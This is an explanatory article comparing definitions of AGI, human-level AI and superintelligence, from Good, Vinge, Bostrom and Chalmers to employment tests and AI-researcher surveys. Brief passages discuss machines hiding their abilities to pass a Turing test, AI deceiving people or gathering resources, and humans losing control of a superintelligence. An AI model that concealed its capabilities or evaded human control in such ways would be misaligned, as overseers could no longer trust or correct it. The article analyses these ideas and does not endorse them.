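# Definitions of advanced and superhuman AI: the human-level standard and its rivals

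## What a definition of advanced AI has to specify

In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, citing OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's response, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), found no definition, test or threshold for AGI in either statement.

AGI is AI with broad abilities, and most authors add that those abilities must match a human's. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives a common definition of AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". Authors set different thresholds, so a claim about AGI means little unless it is clear which definition the speaker is using. Human-level AI and superintelligence are also defined by comparison with humans.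 Human-level AI performs as well as humans over some stated set of tasks. Superintelligence, in the standard sense established by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

### Four choices in any comparison with humans

A definition that compares AI with people has to specify a reference human, meaning the person or group that the machine must match, and a task set, meaning the tasks on which to compare them. It also needs a standard for how well the machine must do the tasks, and conditions that limit its cost, the time it takes, its prior training, the tools it uses and how closely a person supervises it.

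Published definitions of advanced AI often leave several details unspecified. OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans that means, what the AI is smarter at, in which environments, and with what tools and memory.

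In this invented example, whether a machine counts as human-level depends on how the standard is defined. An accounting office has ten kinds of task. Nine are done on a computer, and the tenth is counting stock in a client's warehouse. A machine does each of the nine computer tasks correctly 90 times out of 100, at $40 a job, but cannot count stock. On the same nine tasks, the median bookkeeper is correct 85 times out of 100 and the best bookkeeper 97 times, and each costs $25 a job. Suppose the office calls a machine human-level if it does most of the ten tasks at least as accurately as the median bookkeeper, at any cost. This machine meets that definition. Each later row of the table changes one choice in the definition and keeps the machine the same.

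| Choice changed | New rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most tasks, median bookkeeper, equal accuracy, any cost | Human-level |
| Reference human | Compare with the best bookkeeper | Not human-level: 90 against 97 |
| Task set | Require all ten tasks | Not human-level: it cannot count stock |
| Standard | Require 95 right out of 100 | Not human-level, and the median bookkeeper fails too |
| Conditions | Allow no more than a bookkeeper's cost | Not human-level: $40 against $25 |

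Two people could agree on every measurement of this machine and still disagree about whether it is human-level.

Real proposals differ on these same points. Morris and colleagues specify the reference human with a scale. The lowest level compares the machine with an unskilled person, the next three use the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and at the highest the machine outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means skilled at the task in question, so the comparison group changes from task to task. For English writing, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Few people are competent at law, chemistry and Portuguese, so a machine that reached the median of the skilled group in all three would already have a wider range than almost any individual.

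The task set has varied at least as much. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) lists three versions: everything a person can do, including making coffee or fixing a car; everything a person can do at a computer; and most of the economically valuable part of computer work. The choice between "all" and "most" matters here too. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there must be trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would refute a claim that the model matches all human cognitive abilities, but it would barely weaken a claim that it matches most of them.

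A stricter standard can change a result by a factor of ten. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours at a required success rate of 50%, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Which figure matters depends on how serious the consequences of a failed job are.

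Of the things a definition has to specify, conditions such as cost, speed and training get the least attention, yet they cause many of the problems. In early 2025, Science News reported that OpenAI's o3 model solved visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI at about $30 each in an efficient mode and about $3,000 each in a less efficient one. A definition that ignores cost treats both as the same success. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel finds that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, only faster. Whether that counts for or against the model depends on whether the definition gives credit for speed. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the training because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first.

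A definition also has to specify which tools the system may use. A model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and instructions, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that GPT-6's score on one set of problems could differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface. The definition should also cover supervision. OpenAI's 2018 charter specifies "highly autonomous systems", which rules out a machine that needs a person to check each step, but many other definitions do not mention supervision.

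### Breadth and level

A system's breadth is the range of tasks it can do, and its level is how well it does them. A system can be high on one and low on the other. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models, by contrast, were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues therefore classify systems on a grid of breadth and level. They place AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and superhuman, and ChatGPT, as of 2023, as general but at the lowest level that counts as AI.

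Much confusion about AGI comes from failing to separate breadth from performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether a machine is conscious. The word "general" has only ever referred to breadth. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they were general. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth must come with some minimum performance, since a model that attempts mathematics and code achieves little if it is not reliably correct. Any such minimum is again a choice. Goertzel, who expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving, calls that level "an arbitrary point".

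The human level is harder to use as a standard because machines improve unevenly and reach it at some tasks well before others. Many writers call a system's abilities "jagged" when it is far above humans at some tasks and far below them at others. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that leading chatbots matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple code but stayed near the level of an unskilled person in mathematics and factual accuracy. The pattern has since changed. By the AGI Society's account, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Without human results on both tests, these scores give only a rough idea of how Astra's abilities compare with people's, since 72.6% on a hard test may be better or worse than most people would do.

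When a system's abilities are uneven, whether it meets a definition depends on how the definition combines tasks. If the definition takes an average, great strength in mathematics can make up for an inability to run an errand. If it requires success at every task, the system won't qualify until its weakest ability is good enough, and by then it may have been far better than people at most other things for years. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the full mix of performance levels for each model. They also point out that the order in which abilities arrive can matter for safety, for example if a system gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

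### Where the words came from

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the first well-known comparison of machines with people, an imitation game. He wanted to avoid defining thinking, so he used the game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. This specifies most of the choices above. The task is written conversation, the reference human is the person the machine imitates, and the machine succeeds if the judge cannot tell the difference. Morris and colleagues think the game is a poor test of AGI, partly because it has mostly shown how easy people are to fool, and partly because modern language models already pass some versions of it. But they still follow Turing in assessing what a machine can do, which is easier to measure than whether it thinks and matters more for the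 machine's effects.

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. According to 虎嗅网, by about 2000 people were using it for chess programs, spam filters and talking guides in shopping centres, so researchers who still wanted to build a machine with the full range of human intelligence needed another name.

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and International Security* argued that nanotechnology and AGI had implications far beyond the "revolution in military affairs" that the Pentagon then expected. Gubrud's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take the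 place of human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. The earliest known definition of AGI therefore already combines a comparison with the brain and a claim about the work the machine can do.

The second coinage came in 2001, when a group of researchers was looking for a title for a collection of papers. They had rejected "Real AI" and considered "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" on the group's mailing list. The group settled on the term in 2002, and it spread among researchers through the book, which Goertzel edited, and a series of meetings of the same name. According to 虎嗅网, Gubrud said in an online discussion around 2005, correctly, that the term was eight years old.

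Legg and Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Their definition left out physical work from the start, which casts doubt on part of the history given by Science News. In that account, the term dates from the middle of the 20th century and at first covered physical work, but developers narrowed it later as robotics lagged. Companies did later narrow the tasks further, to economically valuable work.

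### "Super Intelligence" in US federal use

"Superintelligence" has had a second, unrelated meaning since 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It applies to letters, websites, reports and other official documents, but does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants.

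The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing definition in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. The definition doesn't refer to human ability, so it includes an ordinary spam filter. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, concludes that the scope of federal law stays the same unless Congress amends the statutes. Congress could still do so. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The choice of words followed a social media poll rather than any technical threshold. Trump had asked his followers to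 choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

Usage remains mixed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both names on the same State Department web page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Spelling helps a little, since the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and the federal order uses two capitalized words. The difference can matter a great deal in legislation. Six days before the federal order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, aimed at one type of AI (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). If the word were read in the federal sense, the ban would also cover spam filters.

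### What people use the definitions for

Some researchers doubt that AGI is worth defining. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that it does not matter whether today's models are generally intelligent, since they already have large effects on society and the label doesn't help people decide how to use them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agrees about the marketing but adds that the term is not so meaningless to a company that raises money on the promise of achieving it. These are good reasons to distrust AGI as a product label, but they have less force when a practical decision requires a definition. Morris and colleagues argue that shared definitions would help regulators set clear criteria and help researchers compare models and assess their risks.

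The demands on a definition depend on its purpose. A forecaster who gives a date for AGI has to define it as an event that other people can recognise, or nobody can score the forecast. A research goal can be vaguer and still attract talent and money, although Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in Science News that a poorly defined goal comes without a road map.

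Contracts need much more precision, because the parties may gain from opposite readings. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger. The companies have since removed it, and 虎嗅网 reports that they replaced it with fixed terms. Both companies can agree on when a date has passed, though a date is a poor measure of intelligence. When asked in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the word was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that the term has become marketing.

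Laws need similar precision, and a ban is harder still to write because it must describe a machine before anyone has built it. A definition used as a warning must, above all, apply early enough. Morris and colleagues note that some people use AGI to mark the point at which extreme risks begin, when systems might deceive people, gather resources or improve themselves. A system with uneven abilities could be capable of severe harm while still failing at things a child can do. A warning that depends on AI matching humans at every task would then come too late.

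## How writers on superintelligence and the Singularity define it

The early writers on superintelligence wanted to mark the point at which machines would take over the work of improving machines, rather than to grade them. They described that point by comparing machines with people. Their definitions differ in which humans the machine is compared with, which tasks count, and how far ahead the machine has to be.

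### The definitions in their authors' words

The statistician I. J. Good set the strictest standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It has to beat everyone by a wide margin at every intellectual activity, so a machine that was only slightly better than the best human composer at writing string quartets would not qualify.

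Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave a much looser definition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "Singularity" for the change that would follow the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence", after which existing models of the future would stop working. He didn't specify whose intelligence they must exceed, at which tasks, or by how much. Besides a separate machine, a computer network together with its users could qualify, as could a person closely linked to a computer or one with a biologically improved brain. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Whether that combination counted as superhuman in 1993 depends on whether the human used for comparison also has a workstation.

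Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could be superhuman. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster, perhaps a million times faster. A strongly superhuman mind differs in more than speed. Vinge found this difference hard to describe except by comparison with a dog's mind, which might run for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. Later writers disagree about whether speed alone is enough for superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stipulates that extra speed with no other change does not add intelligence, whereas Nick Bostrom counts speed as one of three forms of superintelligence.

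Bostrom has worded the definition of superintelligence in more than one way. The 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and one person easily beats them at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect qualifies if its cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This version omits the example fields and refers to "humans" instead of "the best human brains", although a later chapter again uses the best current minds for comparison.

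Chalmers defines three thresholds. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He does not specify tasks for any of them, because he assumes at first that a single measure gives every system an intelligence value based only on its behaviour. He also fixes the human baseline at current standards and counts people with brain implants as artificial, so that enhanced people cannot keep raising the baseline. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) drops the mouse comparison and defines superintelligence as intelligence far above human levels.

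The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead uses Turing's imitation game as the mark of human-level intelligence. Since 1999 he has predicted that a machine will pass it by 2029. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he takes passing a valid test to mean that an AI has mastered language and common-sense reasoning as well as people have. Turing left most of the procedure open, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who bet against the prediction, wrote their own. Under *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four contestants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Those people must have no enhancement from machine intelligence or genetic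 engineering, so the computer is compared with people as they were in 2001. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) summed up the requirement as communicating by text at least as competently as a person.

| Definition | Reference human | Task set | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" |
| Vinge, greater-than-human intelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Any |
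| Bostrom 1998, superintelligence | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom 2014, superintelligence | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Chalmers, AI | An average human | General intelligence | None |
| Chalmers, AI+ | The most intelligent human | General intelligence | Any |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | General intelligence | As far as that human is beyond a mouse |
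| Kurzweil and Kapor, wager rules | Three unenhanced people | Text conversation | None |

Kurzweil's test doesn't require a machine to surpass humans by any margin, but he expects one that passes to surpass them by a large one. A machine that instantly solved any mathematics problem would give itself away, so it will have to hide much of what it can do to pass. Kurzweil concludes that by then AI will be far beyond the best humans in most fields. Results so far support only part of this. In a study published in PNAS in May 2026, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of head-to-head contests, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026). The models did better when researchers told them to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants, so hiding their abilities did help. But Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 also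 passed a version of the test, and it was nowhere near the best humans in most fields. Evidently, a machine can pass an easier test than the one in Kurzweil's wager long before AI has the abilities he associates with passing.

Kurzweil has used other standards. In an interview with Science Friday, he described AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can do. According to the legal site JD Supra, his AGI has to match the top experts in every field, which no single person has ever done. His Singularity is a further event, the merging of people with AI, which he dates to about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached that date in 2005. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. This standard compares machines with all of humanity,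 and it measures raw computation instead of performance at any task.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's definition was the first premise of an argument, which runs as follows. Good left the fourth step implicit, and Chalmers supplies it.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
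3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. It can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer as well, so it can design a still better one, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He added the condition, which Chalmers omits when quoting him, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes the condition but argues that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

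Everything after the third step depends only on the ability to design machines. Suppose a machine is far better than any engineer at designing AI systems, but writes poor poetry and cannot negotiate a price. It isn't ultraintelligent, but it could start the same process. Good's definition is therefore much stronger than his argument requires.

Good had already published a version that did not require the machine to surpass people at anything in particular. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, he supposed only that someone had designed a machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, that was "good enough" to work on designing a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, he wrote. Good also thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so there would be very little time between having no very good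 machine and having a great many. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen that transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good's broad 1965 definition makes it easier to conclude, as he did, that an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence in general far behind. Under that definition, the first machine has already left it far behind before redesigning anything, so the definition assumes much of what the explosion was supposed to bring about. If each machine were better than the last only at designing machines, the explosion would leave people behind only at that task. Anyone who starts from design ability alone has to show separately that other abilities would rise with it.

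The choice of starting point matters for forecasts. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) notes that recent progress in automating AI research has led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to expect an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. One could check such a forecast by tracking how well AI systems do AI research, without waiting for a machine that surpasses everyone at everything.

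### Chalmers's version without a measure of intelligence

Chalmers first restates the argument in terms of intelligence. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war or a ban. The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

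Much depends on this thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if returns diminish, as in a case Chalmers considers, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never gets much above 21%.

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing, or that a measure made for people would apply to machines. Chalmers therefore replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, which means that systems with more of it can create systems with even more. H is any capacity that people care about and that rises with G, such as a specific reasoning ability.

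The formal version is short. Write G(x) for how much of the capacity a system x has, and G′(x) for the most that x could give to a system it creates. Let AI₀ be people today and AI₁ a system that they create with more G than they have, and call the ratio between the two δ, so that δ = G(AI₁)/G(AI₀) > 1. The main premise is that G′ rises at least in proportion to G, which gives

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).

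People were able to create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. The weaker premise about H is that, for any level of H, systems above some level of G have more H than that. If this premise holds, H explodes along with G.

Even this is more than the argument needs. The two relations have to hold only within one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes. G need not correlate with H directly, as long as it correlates with the ability to create systems that have H. In Chalmers's example, H is happiness, and better designers may be better at designing happy systems without being happier themselves. He also allows that the process could start from a system well below human level overall,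 provided the system could improve itself, although he finds it unclear whether such systems exist.

Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups. One group, structural obstacles, would mean that no useful G exists. People might be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, they might be unable to build anything better than themselves, or returns might diminish as in the example above. He takes diminishing returns most seriously, and replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggests that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it looks, because the argument needs machines that are better at designing machines, and the computers of Turing's day could not design their successors.

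Correlation obstacles would mean that G rises without raising much that people care about. Programming ability might increase greatly while the ability to make peace or wage war stays the same. Abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines, and the uneven abilities of current models suggest that often they don't. Chalmers's premise allows for considerable unevenness, because it requires only that a large enough rise in G eventually raises H, and it doesn't limit how large. In one of his illustrations, a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. If G grew by 10% a generation, it would reach a hundred times the human level after 49 generations, and H would do so after 73. For the 24 generations in between, the systems would be far better than people at programming but wouldn't meet any definition that also requires H.

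Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Disasters or shortages could stop the process, or people or machines could choose not to continue it or actively prevent it. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, though he finds it far from obvious that anything will prevent one.

### The case for requiring nearly all domains

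The best reason to define superintelligence by nearly all abilities, even if one could be enough to start an explosion, is that this leaves hardly any domain in which people could reliably hold an advantage. A machine far ahead of everyone in science might still be easy to deceive, and people could use deception to keep control of it. A machine that could not persuade anybody would depend on human allies. Bostrom's mention of social skills in 1998 is important because it rules out a brilliant machine that any confident person could talk round. Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, in the hope that a team would play better than the computer alone. Such a team makes sense only while the person has something to add, which would rarely be the case once a machine greatly exceeded people in nearly every domain.

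Definitions that say "nearly" or "virtually all" allow exceptions, which makes sense because Good's "all" is so strict. But the case for breadth assumes that the exceptions are unimportant, and "virtually all" doesn't rule out important ones. If long-term planning were an exception, people would still have a valuable advantage. The definition may also require more than a machine would need to overpower people, since Bostrom's own 2014 book singles out a handful of strategic abilities that could be enough.

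The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. According to the statement, many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's 2014 wording but clearer about which humans AI must outperform, since "all humans" includes the best experts. The restriction to cognitive tasks leaves out manual work.

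The breadth of Bostrom's definition suits his argument but works less well in a prohibition. It does make clear that the signatories are not trying to ban a medical system that reads scans better than any doctor. But the definition describes a finished machine, while the prohibition applies to development, and developers may not know in advance which abilities a system will acquire. A system built only to do AI research would fall outside the wording, although it is the kind of machine Good's argument depends on. The prohibition could still cover such a system as a step in developing superintelligence, but someone would have to show that it was leading there.

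### What "domains of interest" and "greatly exceeds" leave open

Bostrom does not specify whose interest makes something a domain of interest, or how finely to divide the domains. Suppose a list has ten domains, one of them social skill, and a machine greatly exceeds people in the other nine. That is 90% of the list, which might pass for "virtually all". If the list instead divides social skill into persuasion, negotiation, teaching, leadership and comforting the bereaved, the same machine greatly exceeds people in nine domains out of fourteen, or 64%. The statement's "essentially all cognitive tasks" has the same problem, and tasks are even easier to split than domains.

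The phrase "all humans" is also ambiguous, since it could mean each person individually or everyone working together. A machine that outperformed every individual mathematician might still do worse than the whole profession, whose members can divide up a problem and check each other's work for decades. Bostrom's 1998 definition uses individual brains as the comparison, and Good's phrase "any man" suggests the same. But organised groups are the more relevant comparison when the concern is whether people could stay in charge, because governments and companies would be the ones trying to do so.

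None of these writers gives a unit for "greatly exceeds". Some tasks have no room for a large margin. If the best bookkeeper gets 97 jobs out of 100 right, a perfect machine gets only three more right. It might also be a thousand times faster, but the writers disagree about whether speed counts. On other tasks, the size of the margin depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure of intelligence that supports the argument for an intelligence explosion can be rescaled so that the argument fails. If four generations of machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each scores ten times as high as the last, but on a logarithmic scale they score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions come from comparing people with one another and with animals, so they are little help in deciding how far above the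 best human a machine would have to be to match the distance between that human and a mouse.

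## AI that can do every human job or task

Most definitions of human-level AI require only that a machine do what people do, so they don't need a measure of how far it surpasses them. In the most common version, a machine qualifies if it can do any job or task that a human can.

People can apply this definition without a theory of intelligence. Those who disagree about whether a machine understands anything can still agree that it kept a company's accounts correctly for a year. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) thought that human intelligence varies too much to allow a comprehensive, detailed measure of AGI, so they adopted a goal based on paid work instead.

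Employers and customers also judge work every day outside the laboratory, and they lose money if they judge badly. A chatbot can pass for human in a short conversation by imitating an ordinary person, but imitation isn't enough to do a job such as fixing a leak. The standard also concerns whether anyone will still need to pay people to work, which most people care about. The blog post *Beyond the Turing Test* says the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job".

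### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace Turing's imitation game. In the passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do measures progress towards human-level AI.

Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with a limited set of built-in abilities and can learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do, rather than a separate machine for each job. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, ranks the employment test as more demanding than two other practical tests, one in which a robot makes coffee in a house it has never seen and one in which it enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

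An examiner running the employment test would need a list of jobs, a machine to try each one, and a rule for counting passes. The six jobs below are among the samples listed in Nilsson's lecture slides. The number of workers in each job, their pay and the test results are invented for a town with 1,000 workers.

| Job | Workers | Yearly pay | Machine can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping cleaner | 400 | $30,000 | No |
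| Roofer's helper | 250 | $40,000 | No |
| Receptionist | 200 | $35,000 | Yes |
| Computer programmer | 80 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Meeting planner | 40 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Financial examiner | 30 | $90,000 | Yes |

The machine can do four of the six jobs, or 67%, but those four employ only 35% of the workers and account for 48% of the pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a modern version that counts by pay. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann's threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by pay, so the machine in this town falls just short at 48%.

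Testing a machine in thousands of jobs would be slow and expensive. The OECD report *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes a cheaper approach. In July 2022, the OECD asked 12 experts to rate whether AI could carry out 13 tasks from occupational performance tests, then had them discuss their disagreements. This produces a rating for each task, but the ratings reflect the experts' beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

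The employment test is about ability, so it requires trials and can't be settled by counting the jobs already automated. An employer may keep a person in a job that a machine could do, because the law requires it or customers prefer it. Another may automate a job and accept worse work.

### Two survey definitions

Surveys of AI researchers use a similar standard but ask when machines will meet it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom based the definition on behaviour because it was unclear whether intelligence could be measured on a single scale. They coined the term HLMI because "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance and "artificial general intelligence" would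 have linked the questionnaire to one group of researchers.

Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. The machine in the invented town meets the first standard because it can do four of the six jobs, but it fails the second.

Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied, and the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 came from a list of the most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The objection has some force, since the median was 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most-cited authors.

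Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have used a stricter definition since 2016. They say HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition replaces "most" with "every" and "at least as well" with "better", and adds a condition on cost. They tell survey respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

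The jury instruction removes an unfair obstacle, since no improvement in a machine's reasoning would make it a legal juror. It is less clear how many other tasks the instruction excludes. Some customers go to a bar partly to talk to a human bartender, and some patients want a human nurse. If respondents ignore every preference of this kind, the standard becomes much easier to meet. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) tells respondents to ignore only tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, so bartending probably still counts.

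*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. The researchers invited everyone they could reach and offered $50 for taking part. They described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people.

Most questions went to random subsets of these respondents. One question was about HLMI and another about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. People usually call these years medians, although they are not the answers of the median respondent.

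| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (full automation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 estimate that full automation was 122 years away comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017).

### Why the answers were about 70 years apart

The two dates seem to be in the wrong order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in any occupation, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. The objection that a job is more than a list of tasks arguably fails, because whatever else the job requires is also a task, and HLMI requires every task. For example, a receptionist who is good at answering the phone and checking in guests also has to notice when an angry caller is the guest at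 the desk, but noticing this could be counted as another task.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain part of the difference, but respondents would have to expect very severe disruption for this assumption to make a 70-year difference.

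Respondents may also have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Their other answers give this explanation only limited support. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers). Healthcare practitioners, a group that includes surgeons, received 56 answers.

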